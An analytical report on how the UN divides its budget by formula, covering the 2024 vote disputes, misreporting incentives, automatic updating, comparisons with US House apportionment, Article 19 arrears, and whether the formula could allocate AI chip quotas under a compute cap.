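On 18 December Russia proposed an amendment to the draft resolution on the scale. It would have added a paragraph on respect for the resolutions of the Assembly and the Security Council, and would have held UN programme managers accountable for violations that affected statistics, population data or the calculation of the scale. The amendment named no territory and would not by itself have changed any state's rate, but like the text from June, it relied on the argument that the UN's data broke existing resolutions, and it singled out population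 data. The two were very probably part of the same complaint.

The Fifth Committee voted on 24 December, the last day of its session. Russia's delegate said he opposed double standards in collecting statistics and discrimination against some member states. Hungary, speaking for the European Union, replied that the committee's job was to settle the formula, not to question the data. According to the United Nations, Ukraine said that Russia wanted to unjustly accuse the UN of bias.

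The Assembly has not kept to the division of labour that Hungary's argument implies. When it adopted the 2022–2024 scale, it noted limitations in the data and asked the Committee on Contributions to consider all relevant data in states' appeals. The 2024 draft also encourages governments to submit their national accounts on time. The better objection to the amendment is that it would have put officials under more political pressure by threatening them with consequences for following one reading of contested resolutions.

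The Fifth Committee rejected the amendment by 67 votes to 21, with 51 abstentions. Delegations that voted for it or abstained outnumbered those that voted against it, 72 to 67. According to the United Nations report on the vote, Brazil, India, Indonesia and Mauritius abstained, although the June text had supported Mauritius's claim to the Chagos Archipelago. The abstentions are hard to interpret because some delegations may have doubted the data, while others probably just wanted to stay out of a quarrel between Russia and Western states.

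Russia then unexpectedly asked for a recorded vote on the scale itself. The Fifth Committee approved it by 151 votes to 5, with Togo abstaining. Belarus, the Comoros, Nicaragua and Sudan voted against it with Russia. The Assembly adopted the resolution later the same day by 157 votes to 5. The same five states voted against it, Cameroon and Guinea abstained, and Togo voted in favour, according to the UN General Assembly voting record.

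The Assembly did not debate the scale before voting, as the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *General Assembly* (2024) shows. Russia also distanced itself from the separate scale for peacekeeping, but let the Assembly adopt it without a vote.

Five member states had something to gain, at least symbolically, from the territorial changes proposed in June: the Comoros, Cyprus, Mauritius, Serbia and Syria. Only the Comoros voted against the scale in the Assembly. Cyprus, Mauritius and Syria voted for it, and Serbia did not take part. Most governments with a territorial grievance were evidently unwilling to delay the whole scale over it. The formula kept the dispute from affecting the rates, but a decision that members had often taken without a vote became a contested one.

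### Do governments understate their income?

None of these disputes involves a government falsifying its accounts to save money. Governments still have an incentive to do so, because every step of the formula starts from figures that they mostly supply themselves.

The International Development Association, the World Bank's fund for poor countries, uses income per person to help decide who can borrow on easy terms. If governments that rely on aid adjust their figures to stay eligible, unusually many of them should report incomes just below the cut-off. In *Does It Pay to Be Poor?* (2017), Andrew Kerner, Morten Jerven and Alison Beatty found signs of this among countries that depend heavily on aid.

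A cluster of figures below a threshold can suggest that someone has adjusted them, but it doesn't show who did it or what the true figures were. Even honest estimates of income in poor countries are very uncertain, so an official can choose a low figure from a plausible range without inventing anything. A result from aid-dependent countries near an eligibility threshold is also weak evidence about richer states, or about states far from any threshold.

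No one seems to have published a test of the same kind for UN contributions. The formula helps narrow the search, because at least 23 states pay an amount already fixed by the floor or one of the ceilings and would gain nothing from a small understatement.

Most other states would gain little. Take a country with half the world's average income per person that pays 0.1 per cent of the budget, or $3.45 million a year. If it understated its income by 5 per cent in every year of the base period, its share of world income would fall by about 5 per cent and its discount would grow:

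0.95 × (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.475) / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 0.918

Understating its income would save the country about 8 per cent of its UN dues, or $280,000 a year. Few finance ministries would falsify six years of national accounts for that, especially since lenders and investors read the same figures. Cheap loans are worth far more to a poor country than lower dues, so if it does understate its income, the lower dues are more likely to be a side effect than the motive.

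The incentive to misreport is much stronger for a large economy near the income threshold. China was below the threshold in the six-year run, which kept its rate about two percentage points lower than if it had been above in both runs, saving it $69 million a year. A researcher testing for misreporting could start with the states close to the threshold, and would have to check their population figures as well as their incomes.

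## Has the update ever been made automatic, and did that reduce bargaining?

No state's share of the UN budget has ever changed without a decision by the General Assembly. An automatic update would remove that step. The UN has discussed something like it since 1997, and one treaty body has come close to it. The United States has used an automatic rule to divide the seats in its House of Representatives since the 1930 census.

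### Annual recalculation at the UN

The proposal before the UN Committee on Contributions is to rerun the formula before the second and third years of each scale. Each time, both runs would drop their oldest year of data and add the newest. For the present scale, that would have meant the following base periods:

| Rates for | Six-year run | Three-year run |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 2017–2022 | 2020–2022 |
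| 2026 | 2018–2023 | 2021–2023 |
| 2027 | 2019–2024 | 2022–2024 |

Supporters would keep the formula fixed for the three years and update only the statistics. The UN General Assembly already fixes the formula for that long, as its resolution of December 2024 sets the elements of the scale for 2025–2027.

The case for annual recalculation is strongest for states whose incomes suddenly collapse. Suppose a war halved a country's income in 2023 and it stayed at that level. Under the current system, the country's rate would not reflect this until 2028. With annual recalculation, 2023 would have a weight of about a quarter in the 2026 rates, so the income used in the formula would fall by roughly 12.5 per cent. In the 2027 rates, 2023 and 2024 together would have a weight of about half, and the fall would reach 25 per cent. Supporters also point out that each recalculation would include late questionnaires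 and revised figures, which now have to wait for the next scale.

For most states the gain would be smaller. Annual recalculation would keep the average age of the data at 4.75 years, one year less than the present average over a three-year scale.

Supporters also expect annual updates to make jumps smaller. If China's last increase of 31.1 per cent had come in three equal steps, each would have been about 9.4 per cent. But a state that crosses the low-income threshold would still get that whole jump within a single run of the formula. A state close to the world average might switch between receiving relief and paying for it every year instead of every three years. The Committee expects annual updates to smooth large increases only in some cases.

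Many members of the Committee oppose the idea, arguing that finance ministries need stable, predictable dues when they draw up national budgets. Fixed rates provide only part of that stability, because the Assembly also sets the UN's annual budget. It approved $3.72 billion for 2025, according to the United Nations. The 2026 budget is $3.45 billion, so a state with an unchanged rate saw its bill fall by about 7 per cent.

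Opponents also argue, more practically, that annual updates would disrupt peacekeeping funding. Peacekeeping budgets run from July to June, while the scale changes in January. If rates changed every January, the UN could bill members for no more than six months of peacekeeping at a time, and missions could run short of cash between bills. Some organizations that copy the UN scale would also have trouble keeping up with annual changes.

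The main legal obstacle to recalculating the rates every year is rule 160, which normally rules out a general revision within three years, so the UN might have to amend it. The UN Committee on Contributions called annual recalculation "automatic" in 1997, but it expects that the Assembly would have to approve the new rates every year instead of every three years. Delegates would have less to argue about before the extra votes if the formula stayed fixed, but Russia's complaint in 2024 was about the data, and Russia could repeat it every year.

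The Assembly could avoid the extra votes by approving the formula once and accepting in advance whatever rates it produced. The Committee comes close to raising this option when it lists how much the Assembly should delegate to it among the matters still to settle. Under this option, the Assembly would give up control that it has been careful to keep.

The Committee considers annual recalculation of the rates technically feasible. But in June 2025 it again decided to study the question further, according to the United Nations.

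### Organizations that copy the UN's shares

Several international bodies use the UN's assessment rates instead of designing their own formula. Each has to adjust the rates because its membership differs from the UN's, so its members' UN rates don't add up to 100 per cent.

The International Organization for Migration (IOM) makes the simplest adjustment. IOM (2024) found that its members' UN rates came to 95.874 per cent and multiplied every rate by the same factor:

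100 / 95.874 = 1.04304

This raises the United States' share from 22 to 22.948 per cent, above the UN's ceiling, and Bangladesh's from 0.010 to 0.0104 per cent. The organization applies each UN scale a year late, so in 2025 China paid 15.911 per cent, based on the UN's 2024 rates. Governments still have to approve the table, but the organization's Council authorized a standing committee to adopt the 2025 scale on the understanding that it would match the UN's.

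The UN Industrial Development Organization (UNIDO) has a harder problem. The United States, the United Kingdom, France, Canada and Australia are not members, and the UN rates of those that are come to only 62.491 per cent. In UNIDO's *Scale of assessments for the fiscal period 2026–2027* (2025), the secretariat holds 27 states at the floor, eight least developed countries at 0.010 per cent and China at 22 per cent. It then multiplies the other rates by

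(100 − 22 − 0.027 − 0.080) / 42.380 = 1.838

Without the limit on China, the factor would have been about 1.601 and China would have paid 32 per cent. The limit therefore raises most other members' rates by almost 15 per cent. Japan, for example, pays 12.738 per cent instead of about 11.1 per cent.

UNIDO's constitution permits a maximum rate of 25 per cent, while the UN's ceiling is 22. Member states had to decide which to apply when the calculation for 2002–2003 put one member, almost certainly Japan, above both. They chose the UN's ceiling in 2001 and have followed the same principle since. In its draft decision for 2025, the secretariat proposed that future scales use the minimum and maximum rates most recently approved by the General Assembly. If the Assembly then changed its ceiling, the ceiling UNIDO applies would change too. Member states would still have to adopt each scale by a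 two-thirds majority of those voting, first on the board and then in the full conference.

The parties to the UN climate convention also copy the scale, but they adopt their version by consensus. This can delay updates, as UNFCCC's *Revised indicative contributions for 2025* (2025) shows. The Assembly adopted its new scale in December 2024, after the climate parties had already approved a table for 2024–2025 based on the old one. The convention's secretariat billed them for 2025 using that table and left the revision for them to consider at their conference in November 2025. The revision would raise China's bill from €4.97 million to €6.51 million and lower Japan's by €359,000.

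The parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity dealt with this timing problem in a footnote. They adopted a budget for 2025 and 2026 using the old UN scale and agreed in the same decision that the new scale would replace it when it came out. The Assembly adopted the new scale on 24 December 2024, and on 3 February 2025 the Convention on Biological Diversity (2025) sent governments the updated table without another decision by the parties. The parties to the Cartagena Protocol, an agreement on genetically modified organisms, had made the same arrangement (Convention on Biological Diversity, *Core Programme Budget of the Cartagena Protocol*, 2025).

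| Organization | Adjustment to most UN rates | Approval needed for the new table |
|---|---|---|
| International Organization for Migration | × 1.043 | A standing committee, with authority from the Council |
| UNIDO | × 1.838 | Two-thirds of those voting, on the board and in the conference |
| UN climate convention | × 0.975 | Consensus of the parties |
| Convention on Biological Diversity | × 1.302 | None beyond the original budget decision |

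The parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity came closest to an automatic update because they consented before they knew the figures. The small sums probably helped. China's share of the convention's core budget for 2025 is about $3.1 million, while its share of the UN's regular budget for 2026 is $690 million.

Copying the UN scale also saves these organizations from negotiating over debt, base periods and exchange rates, because the General Assembly does it for them. IOM's proposal for 2025 is a page of text with a table attached. But their shares now depend on what the Assembly negotiates, including the American ceiling, which it accepted for reasons unrelated to migration or industrial development. UNIDO, to which the United States doesn't belong, now applies that ceiling to China.

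### Moving states between peacekeeping levels

The UN has a partly automatic rule for sharing the cost of peacekeeping. The five permanent members of the Security Council pay a surcharge that covers the discounts most other states receive on their regular rates.

Before 2001 the UN General Assembly sorted states into groups by name and had to pass a decision to move one. In December 2000 it was still making such arrangements for Tuvalu, Yugoslavia, South Africa and Cambodia. South Korea got its own schedule, under which it would pay 36 per cent of its regular rate from July 2001, rising by 16 percentage points each year until it paid the full rate in 2005.

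The same resolution created ten levels, designed for "automatic, predictable movement between categories". Every three years, the Secretary-General compares each state's income per person with the world average and updates the list. The examples in the table come from the United Nations' *Implementation of General Assembly resolutions 55/235 and 55/236* (2024).

| Income per person | Discount on the regular rate | Examples, 2025–2027 |
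|---|---|---|
| At least 2 times the world average | None | Japan, Germany |
| 1.8 to 2 times | 20 per cent | No state at present |
| 1.6 to 1.8 times | 40 per cent | Greece, Latvia |
| 1.4 to 1.6 times | 60 per cent | Hungary, Uruguay |
| 1.2 to 1.4 times | 70 per cent | Chile, Poland |
| Below 1.2 times | 80 per cent | Costa Rica, India |
| Least developed countries, at any income | 90 per cent | Bangladesh, Ethiopia |

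Poland's regular rate is 0.831 per cent. With a discount of 70 per cent, it pays 0.2493 per cent of peacekeeping costs.

The discounts change in steps, although *Financing UN Peacekeeping* (2019), a brief from the International Peace Institute, presents them as a sliding scale. A state with income per person just below 1.2 times the world average pays a fifth of its regular rate, while one just above that threshold pays three-tenths, or 50 percent more. Once a state's income per person reaches twice the average, it pays the full rate.

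The Assembly foresaw the problem and phases in the larger increases. A state that rises two levels has two years to reach its new rate, and a state that rises three or more levels has three years. Czechia had a 40 per cent discount in 2024 and is losing all of it over three years. It pays 73.3 per cent of its regular rate in 2025, 86.7 per cent in 2026 and the full rate in 2027. The regular scale has no such phase-in for states that cross its income threshold.

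Even so, some discounts are reserved for particular states. Brunei, Kuwait, Qatar, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates have received a 7.5 per cent discount since the system began. They are rich enough to pay the full rate, but their level is defined only by a list of their names. In December 2024 the Assembly's president and the chair of the Fifth Committee announced an understanding that the Bahamas, Bahrain and Saudi Arabia would also get 7.5 per cent, as an exception for 2025–2027. All three had already paid 92.5 per cent of their regular rates in 2024, so the exception extended an existing discount.

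The latest exception is worth 0.096 percentage points, or about $960,000 for every billion dollars of peacekeeping costs, and almost all of it goes to Saudi Arabia. China covers nearly two-fifths of that. Bulgaria and Romania, by contrast, have volunteered to pay 30 per cent of their regular rates instead of the 20 per cent the rule allows.

The rule therefore determines most placements without negotiation, but eight rich states have discounts that members granted to them by name. The UN General Assembly still makes the final decision. In 2015 it reaffirmed that the peacekeeping scale was its prerogative, and it endorses each new list of levels.

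### How Congress made House seats automatic

The United States has more experience with a rule that takes effect automatically. The Constitution requires a census every ten years and divides the seats in the House of Representatives among the states by population. Every state wants more seats, whereas countries want lower UN dues.

Congress passed a new apportionment law after each of the first 13 censuses, from 1790 to 1910. It usually enlarged the House, which made agreement easier because growing states could gain seats while few others lost any. The House grew from 65 members in 1789 to 435 by 1913.

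The 1920 census was the first to find more Americans living in towns and cities than in the countryside. In January 1921 the House rejected a plan to expand to 483 seats so that no state would lose any. It instead passed a bill that kept the number at 435 and would have taken seats from eleven states, but the Senate never voted on it. Opponents argued that wartime work had drawn people to the cities temporarily, and that a census taken in January had missed farm workers. Members also fought over whether to count immigrants without citizenship, and whether Southern states should lose seats for preventing Black citizens from voting. Congress did not agree on a new apportionment for the rest of the decade, so House seats in the elections from 1922 to 1930 were still divided according to the 1910 census.

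With another census approaching, Congress passed a permanent rule for apportioning House seats in June 1929. After each census, the president would report every state's population and the number of seats it would have in a House of the existing size. The reported apportionment would take effect unless Congress passed a different one, so a group of states that disliked the result could no longer block it by preventing a vote.

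The rule worked immediately. After the 1930 census, 21 states lost a total of 27 seats and California's delegation grew from 11 to 20. States have received new allocations after every census since.

#### The method and the last seat

A population formula rarely gives whole numbers, so someone has to choose a method of rounding. Congress had two main candidates. Both hand out seats one at a time, each to the state with the highest priority number. For a state with population P that is waiting for its nth seat, the priority numbers are

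major fractions: P / (n − ½)

equal proportions: P / √(n × (n − 1))

In 1930 the two methods gave identical results. In 1940 they disagreed about one seat, which would be either Arkansas's seventh or Michigan's eighteenth.

| Method | Arkansas (population 1,949,387) | Michigan (population 5,256,106) | Seat goes to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major fractions | 299,906 | 300,349 | Michigan |
| Equal proportions | 300,797 | 300,472 | Arkansas |

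The 1929 law kept the method of the previous apportionment, major fractions, which would have given the seat to Michigan. Arkansas reliably elected Democrats, and the Democrats controlled Congress. In 1941 they changed the method to equal proportions, which let Arkansas keep its seat. Republicans and Michigan's Democrats opposed the change. Mathematicians had defended equal proportions on its merits for years, but the vote followed party interest closely.

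This is the only time Congress has replaced the automatic result. The change moved one seat out of 435, and equal proportions has been the method ever since. Montana challenged the method after the 1990 census reduced the state to a single district of about 800,000 people, when the national average was about 572,000. In 1992 the Supreme Court unanimously upheld Congress's right to choose the method.

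#### The count and the district lines

Once the method was settled, states and parties had more reason to fight over the population figures. Massachusetts lost a seat to Washington state after the 1990 census because of how the Census Bureau allocated federal employees serving overseas, and it sued without success. In 1999 the Supreme Court ruled that federal law did not allow the bureau to use statistical sampling for apportionment, which many Democrats wanted in order to correct for people the census misses. Utah fell fewer than 900 people short of another seat after the 2000 census. It challenged the bureau's practice of estimating how many people lived in some households that had not replied, and lost.

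In July 2020 President Trump ordered officials to leave unauthorized immigrants out of the apportionment figures. The Supreme Court dismissed a challenge that December as premature, and President Biden revoked the order on his first day in office. In the apportionment that followed, New York lost a seat it would have kept if the census had counted 89 more of its residents. When margins are this small, a slight change in the definition of a resident can matter more than the choice of formula.

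The 1929 law also shifted a conflict from Congress to the states. It left out an earlier law's requirement that districts within a state be compact and nearly equal in population, and in 1932 the Supreme Court held that this requirement had lapsed. Rural politicians who controlled state legislatures could then keep their advantage by drawing unequal districts or leaving old ones in place. By the early 1960s, one district in Georgia had 823,680 people and another had 272,154. In 1964, the Supreme Court finally required districts within a state to have populations as nearly equal as practicable.

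The House has also stayed at 435 seats since 1913, apart from a few years after Alaska and Hawaii became states. Over that time, the average number of people per member has risen from about 210,000 to about 761,000. Congress could enlarge the House by ordinary law, but now that reapportionment is automatic, it no longer has a regular occasion to discuss doing so.

Congress reapportioned House seats far more reliably before 1920 than in the 1920s, so the automatic rule did not end a permanent deadlock. It mattered because members were no longer willing to secure agreement by adding seats. Once the total was fixed, a state could gain a seat only if another state lost one.

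### Why politicians index, and when they override

Legislators who agree to indexation give up the chance to take credit for raising benefits or protecting their constituents. In *Automatic Government* (1988), a study of indexation in American policy, the political scientist Kent Weaver asks why they ever agree to it.

Weaver explains indexation by politicians' desire to claim credit for popular decisions, to avoid blame for unpopular ones, and sometimes to enact what they consider good policy. Voters tend to notice losses more than equal gains, so avoiding blame can matter more to politicians than claiming credit. Indexation becomes attractive to them when a decision will mostly bring complaints, or when they fear how their colleagues would use the discretion.

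In 1972 the US Congress made increases in Social Security, the public pension system, automatic by tying them to consumer prices from 1975. It had been raising benefits far faster than prices, by 15 per cent in 1970, 10 per cent in 1971 and 20 per cent in 1972. Many supporters of the programme backed the index to protect pensioners from inflation, while some fiscal conservatives backed it because they hoped it would stop Congress from voting for larger increases before elections.

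The conservatives were partly disappointed. Inflation rose sharply in the 1970s, and a mistake in the 1972 formula counted it twice for future retirees. Congress had to correct the formula in 1977. When updates are automatic, a mistake in the formula can grow for years before anyone has to vote on it.

Cutting an indexed benefit is difficult because the loss is visible and voters know whom to blame. In May 1985 the Senate voted to skip a year's increase in Social Security, with Vice-President Bush breaking a tie, but President Reagan soon abandoned the plan. Congress had managed to delay the yearly increase by six months in 1983, as part of a larger rescue package. A bipartisan commission had prepared the package and leaders of both parties supported it, so neither party had to take all the blame.

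Congress has treated its own pay in the opposite way. In 1975 it gave members automatic raises in line with those of other federal employees, but it soon began voting to refuse them. Members blocked every scheduled raise from 2010 to 2025, leaving their salary at $174,000. Congress wanted to avoid blame in both cases, because voters would have resented losing the first automatic increase and would also have resented members for accepting the second.

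Weaver wrote about domestic programmes, but his account fits the UN reasonably well. A foreign ministry whose dues rise by a third can tell its parliament that the increase came from the formula. It can already do this when the scale is updated every three years, so annual recalculation would give it little more protection from blame. Without a vote, the ministry would also lose the chance to object to its new rate or ask for something in return, and even a government that expects to accept the rate may want that chance.

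### Where the bargaining went

How much automatic updates reduced bargaining depended heavily on what happened when no one acted. Under the 1929 law, new House shares took effect unless Congress stopped them, so states that were losing seats needed a majority to change the result. At the UN, members must adopt a scale or have none for the following year. The parties to the biodiversity convention followed the American pattern when they accepted the next UN scale in advance. Annual recalculation by the Committee on Contributions would not follow that pattern if members still had to vote on the scale each year.

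Indexation was best at ending arguments about individual shares. Members of Congress no longer have to propose taking a seat from a particular state, and the Assembly no longer writes a separate schedule each time a country such as South Korea becomes richer. Much of the conflict moved to the census and district lines, or to small exceptions such as the Saudi discount. That was still some progress, because a dispute over one seat or a 7.5 per cent discount threatens an agreement less than a dispute over everyone's share, and courts can settle disputes about counting more easily than disputes about power.

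These rules did not cover other conflicts. The House formula does not determine how many seats there should be, and the UN scale does not determine the size of the budget. A formula also cannot make anyone comply. The House would refuse to seat an extra member from a state that had lost a seat, but a UN member can accept its rate and then not pay. Members owed a record $1.6 billion at the end of 2025, according to the United Nations' *Amid Record High Arrears, UN Struggling to Survive as Organization*, and the UN began 2026 by restricting its spending to save cash.

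## Does a rule for sharing a bill also work for sharing permitted compute?

The main objection to using the scale of assessments as a model for compute quotas is that the scale divides a bill, while quotas would divide permitted compute. Member states agreed on the formula's discounts and limits while each was trying to pay less. If the same percentages decided how much compute a state could have, most governments would have to argue against the rules they now defend.

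Suppose states capped the world's stock of advanced AI chips at 20 million, about today's number, and divided it according to the current UN scale. The last column shows how the formula's adjustments would change each quota, compared with a division by income alone.

| Member state | Chips, by share of world income | Chips, by UN assessment rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 4,995,200 | 4,400,000 | −595,200 |
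| China | 3,689,600 | 4,000,800 | +311,200 |
| Germany | 904,200 | 1,138,400 | +234,200 |
| India | 630,600 | 221,200 | −409,400 |
| Bangladesh | 92,000 | 2,000 | −90,000 |

Used this way, the formula would take chips from poor countries and give most of them to rich ones. The low per capita income adjustment alone would move 7.897 points, or almost 1.6 million chips.

### What each element would do to a quota

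Bangladesh has 0.460 per cent of world income and pays 0.010 per cent of the UN's bill, which saves it about $15.5 million a year. Applied to a compute quota, the same reduction would cut the number of chips it is allowed by 98 per cent. A treaty could reverse the adjustment so that poor states' quotas rose. Even then, the relief would be worth less to them than a lower bill, which saves any state money at once because every state has to pay its dues. Permission to own 92,000 chips is valuable only to a country that can buy and power them, or that may sell its allowance.

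The ceiling now cuts the United States' share of the budget by 3.283 percentage points. Under a compute cap it would restrain the largest holder far more severely than the table suggests, because American companies' share of the world's compute is much larger than the country's share of world income. If the United States held three-quarters of the 20 million chips, roughly its share of advanced AI clusters in May 2025, a 22 per cent ceiling would cut its stock from 15 million to 4.4 million. Members would switch sides on the ceiling, and the Group of 77, which now calls it a distortion, would probably want a low one.

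The United States would still have bargaining power in talks on compute, however. In 2000 it obtained a lower ceiling because it was withholding money that the UN needed. In talks on compute it could threaten not to join, and it would use that threat to get a higher ceiling or none at all. The UN's 22 percent ceiling therefore has no value as a precedent for quotas. The official reason for having a ceiling is more relevant. According to ISHR, a Geneva-based human rights organization, the ceiling was meant to keep the UN from relying too much on one member's money. A ceiling on quotas could similarly keep one country from dominating the world's permitted compute.

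The floor of 0.001 per cent would become a benefit, because as a quota it would guarantee even the smallest state 200 chips. The debt-burden adjustment would hurt the states it now helps. It also has no obvious purpose in a compute treaty, since a country's foreign debt is a poor guide to how much compute it should have.

The jump at the income threshold would also benefit the country that crosses it instead of burdening it. The 3.1 points that the jump added to China's rate would give China an extra 620,000 chips, and the objections would come from all the other countries.

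### A reason to overstate income

Governments that want lower UN dues have a reason to understate national income, but doing so also makes their countries look poorer to lenders and investors. If compute quotas rose with income, some of the present checks on misreporting would stop working, because overstating income would win a country a larger quota and also make it look richer to lenders.

Higher UN dues would only weakly penalize a country for overstating its income. If Germany overstated its income by 5 per cent, its regular-budget dues would rise by about $9.8 million a year, while a quota based on income would grow by about 45,000 chips. Germany would pay a little over $200 a year for each extra chip, a tiny fraction of what an advanced AI chip costs.

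States would still have reason to check each other's figures if the formula divided permitted compute instead of a bill. Shares add up to 100 per cent in both cases, so other states lose when one misreports. Rivals' reason to check would be at least as strong as it is now, and probably stronger.

### Has the formula lasted because little money is involved?

Human Rights Watch (2026) compares the UN's regular budget of $3.45 billion with the US State Department's $50.7 billion. The American bill for 2026 is about $767 million, according to The Hitavada's *'UN risks going broke by Aug end'* (2026), or 1.5 per cent of the State Department's budget. China's bill came to $641 million. This is less than its 20.004 per cent share of the UN budget because the UN deducts a credit from the bills of countries that do not tax its staff's earnings, as Council on Foreign Relations' *How Much Does the U.S.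 Fund the United Nations?* explains.

Countries have much more at stake in compute quotas than in UN dues. One per cent of this year's investment in data centres is about $10 billion, nearly 300 times the value of one percentage point of the UN budget. Even that comparison leaves out most of the difference, because access to compute affects how fast a country's economy grows and how capable its armed forces are. China complained about the last increase in its UN rate, which cost it about $164 million a year, but kept paying. No government would accept losing a similar proportion of its compute so readily.

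The formula has plausibly lasted, then, because losing the argument costs governments little money. But this is not the whole explanation. More money depends on the scale than the regular budget suggests, because it is also the starting point for dividing a peacekeeping budget of $5.1 billion. Low stakes also don't guarantee agreement, since states fight over very small sums. The Assembly has left the repayment period for debt unsettled for years, although only 0.12 points are at issue.

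The best counterexample is the apportionment of seats in the US House of Representatives. Seats carry political power and their total is fixed, as total compute would be under a cap. The automatic rule for dividing them among the states has still stayed in use through ten censuses, so a formula can divide something that states badly want.

But when Michigan lost a House seat to Arkansas in 1941, it could not leave the Union or send an extra member to Washington anyway. A country that disliked its compute quota could withdraw from the treaty or build more data centres than the treaty allowed. In return for staying within its quota, a large country would get its rivals' restraint. A government that feared what those rivals would build might value that highly, but only while it believed they were complying. The high stakes are therefore a bigger obstacle to enforcing quotas than to setting them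 by formula, and the UN's record on enforcement is poor.

### How Article 19 works

UN members must pay within 30 days of receiving their bills in January. The main sanction for not paying is that members lose their General Assembly vote under Article 19 once their arrears reach two full years of contributions. These arrears include unpaid contributions to peacekeeping and the international tribunals as well as the regular budget.

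A state that is billed $100 million every year can run up a debt of $199 million and still vote. It can then keep its vote indefinitely by paying about $100 million a year, without ever clearing the old debt. Article 19 limits how much a state can owe but does little to make it pay on time. The NYU Center on International Cooperation points out that late or partial payment has no enforceable consequence other than the loss of the vote.

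The loss of the vote is automatic. A UN spokesman said it is not a decision of the Secretary-General (China Daily, 2026). Members have to act only to let a state keep its vote, so this default is stronger than the one for the scale itself.

The penalty is narrow, though, because it doesn't affect voting in the Security Council. Gabon was one of six states that lost their Assembly votes in the round described in Asharq Al-Awsat's *Lebanon, South Sudan Lose UN Voting Rights Over Dues*, but it was a member of the Security Council at the time and went on voting there. The United States would likewise keep its Council seat and veto if it lost its Assembly vote. In October 2025 Iraq, speaking for the Group of 77, complained that the largest debtor also kept its special privileges in the Security Council, according to the United Nations' *Speakers Suggest Delaying Credit Returns, Call Out United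 States' Payment Defaults* (2025).

A legislature can also replace the agreed share with one it prefers. In 1994 the US Congress capped American payments for peacekeeping at 25 per cent of the total. The UN currently assesses the United States at 26.15 per cent, so on a budget of $5.1 billion the difference adds about $59 million to American arrears each year. Congress often waived the cap until 2017. Human Rights Watch reports that by 2025 the cap alone had produced more than a billion dollars of debt. A parliament that thought its compute quota too small could similarly license more data centres than the treaty allowed.

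### The cash crisis of 2025 and 2026

Members owed the United Nations a record $1.6 billion at the end of 2025, even though 151 of the 193 had paid that year's dues in full, more than in all but three years since 2001, according to its payment record (United Nations, 2026). The unpaid money was owed by the few states with the largest dues.

The United States and China together account for 42 per cent of the budget, which is why GZERO Media's *The UN's "major donor syndrome"* (2026) traces much of the problem to a very small number of countries. The United States paid nothing in 2025. China pays in full but late. Global Issues' *UN chief warns unpaid dues near $1.6 billion, as budget cuts deepen* (2025) reported that China's 2024 dues arrived on 27 December 2024 and its 2025 dues on 29 October 2025. An organization with hardly any reserves can run out of money while waiting for even a reliable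 payer of that size.

In January 2026 Secretary-General António Guterres told all members in a letter that the UN faced "imminent financial collapse". The United States then owed nearly $2.2 billion in overdue and current dues, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). It paid $160 million in February. At the end of April China still owed $429 million, about two-thirds of its bill for the year, and in July the UN's controller warned that there was no cash for the regular budget beyond August.

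| Date | Unpaid regular-budget dues, all members | Owed by the United States |
|---|---|---|
| 30 September 2025 | $1.87 billion | $1.5 billion |
| 30 April 2026 | $2.8 billion | About $2.0 billion |
| 30 September 2026 | $1.46 billion | $1.31 billion |

The April total is high partly because the UN sends out its bills in January, so it is fairer to compare the two September figures. Total debt fell by more than a fifth over the year, but the American share rose from about 80 to 90 per cent.

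#### Returning money that never arrived

One of the UN's rules was making the shortage worse. For 75 years, the UN had to return unspent funds to members as credits against future bills, even if it had underspent only because some members had not paid.

Suppose the budget is $100 million and a state with a 22 per cent share pays nothing. The UN collects $78 million and spends it. The old rule would then require the UN to credit members with the $22 million it had not collected, including $4.84 million to the state that had paid nothing. These credits would reduce later bills, so the UN would start with even less cash.

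On 30 June 2026 the General Assembly changed the rule on unspent funds for a four-year trial period. The UN will now return unspent funds only when it has received the money. It had expected to return $1.5 billion within twelve months but will instead return about $320 million, according to the United Nations' *Fifth Committee Approves Landmark Decision to Ease UN's Chronic Liquidity Crisis* (2026). The committee approved the change by consensus.

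Members can therefore repair a bad financial rule when the whole organization is in danger. But the repair only stops non-payment from doing extra damage and puts no new pressure on the state that doesn't pay. Xinhua's *UN reform of budget rule is not a fix* (2026) reports that the controller compared the UN to a boat that can now reach the coast for repairs but may not be strong enough to keep sailing.

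#### Where things stood in October 2026

China completed its payment on 1 September. Two weeks later, the United States paid $725 million towards the regular budget, having just paid $102 million for peacekeeping. A UN spokesman said the United States therefore no longer risked losing its vote in 2027, according to RYT9's Thai report *สหรัฐยอมจ่าย 725 ล้านดอลล์ให้ UN หวังรักษาสิทธิออกเสียงใน UNGA* (2026).

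This is the best evidence that Article 19 has some force. A year earlier, *Is the U.S. at risk of losing its vote at the UN?* (2025), an article in Eugene Chen's newsletter casquebleu, estimated that the United States might have to pay around $1 billion to keep its vote in 2027. Chen thought such a payment highly unlikely. With the February instalment, American payments in 2026 came to $987 million. The vote may not have been the only motive, since the Trump administration had been demanding reforms in exchange for its support, as The Pioneer's *US to pay $850 million of $5 billion owed to United Nations* (2026) describes. Still, the total is very close to what a government would pay if it only wanted to keep its vote. Chen also expects the United States to have to pay about a full year's dues in 2027 and every year after that to keep its vote.

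On 30 September the United States still owed $1.31 billion to the regular budget and $2.95 billion for peacekeeping, according to the Congressional Research Service's *United Nations Issues* (2026). It keeps its vote despite owing more than $4 billion in total. By 1 October 143 members had paid their 2026 regular dues in full, but only 55 of them had paid on time. The Democratic Republic of the Congo and Ethiopia, which owed $317,897 each, paid in January.

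The United States can easily afford its UN bill, but it withheld money because withholding gives it influence over the UN. If states obeyed the formula because the sums were small, it should have been among the first to pay. A state with that much influence over a compute treaty would have a stronger motive to use it.

Guterres has proposed a 2027 budget 1.2 per cent below the 2026 level. *'Need for UN has never been greater,' UN chief says* (Global Issues, 2026) reports that he told the Fifth Committee efficiency could not make up for unstable finances.

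### Late payments and excess compute

A state that pays its dues late can repair most of the harm, but not all of it. China's payment in September was as useful for the UN's remaining bills as it would have been in February. But during the cash shortage of 2025, the UN closed the building of its regional commission for Asia and the Pacific for months. By the spring of 2026, the UN owed about $483 million to countries, many of them poor, that had supplied equipment for peacekeeping.

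Whether a country can make up for exceeding its compute quota depends on what the quota is for. Suppose a country with a quota of 200,000 chips runs 300,000 one year and 100,000 the next, so that its average equals the quota. If the treaty was meant to limit electricity use, or total operations over several years, the lower second year makes up for the first. If the treaty was meant to keep anyone from building a dangerous AI system, running fewer chips later may not help, because the country could have trained the system in the first year and would still have it.

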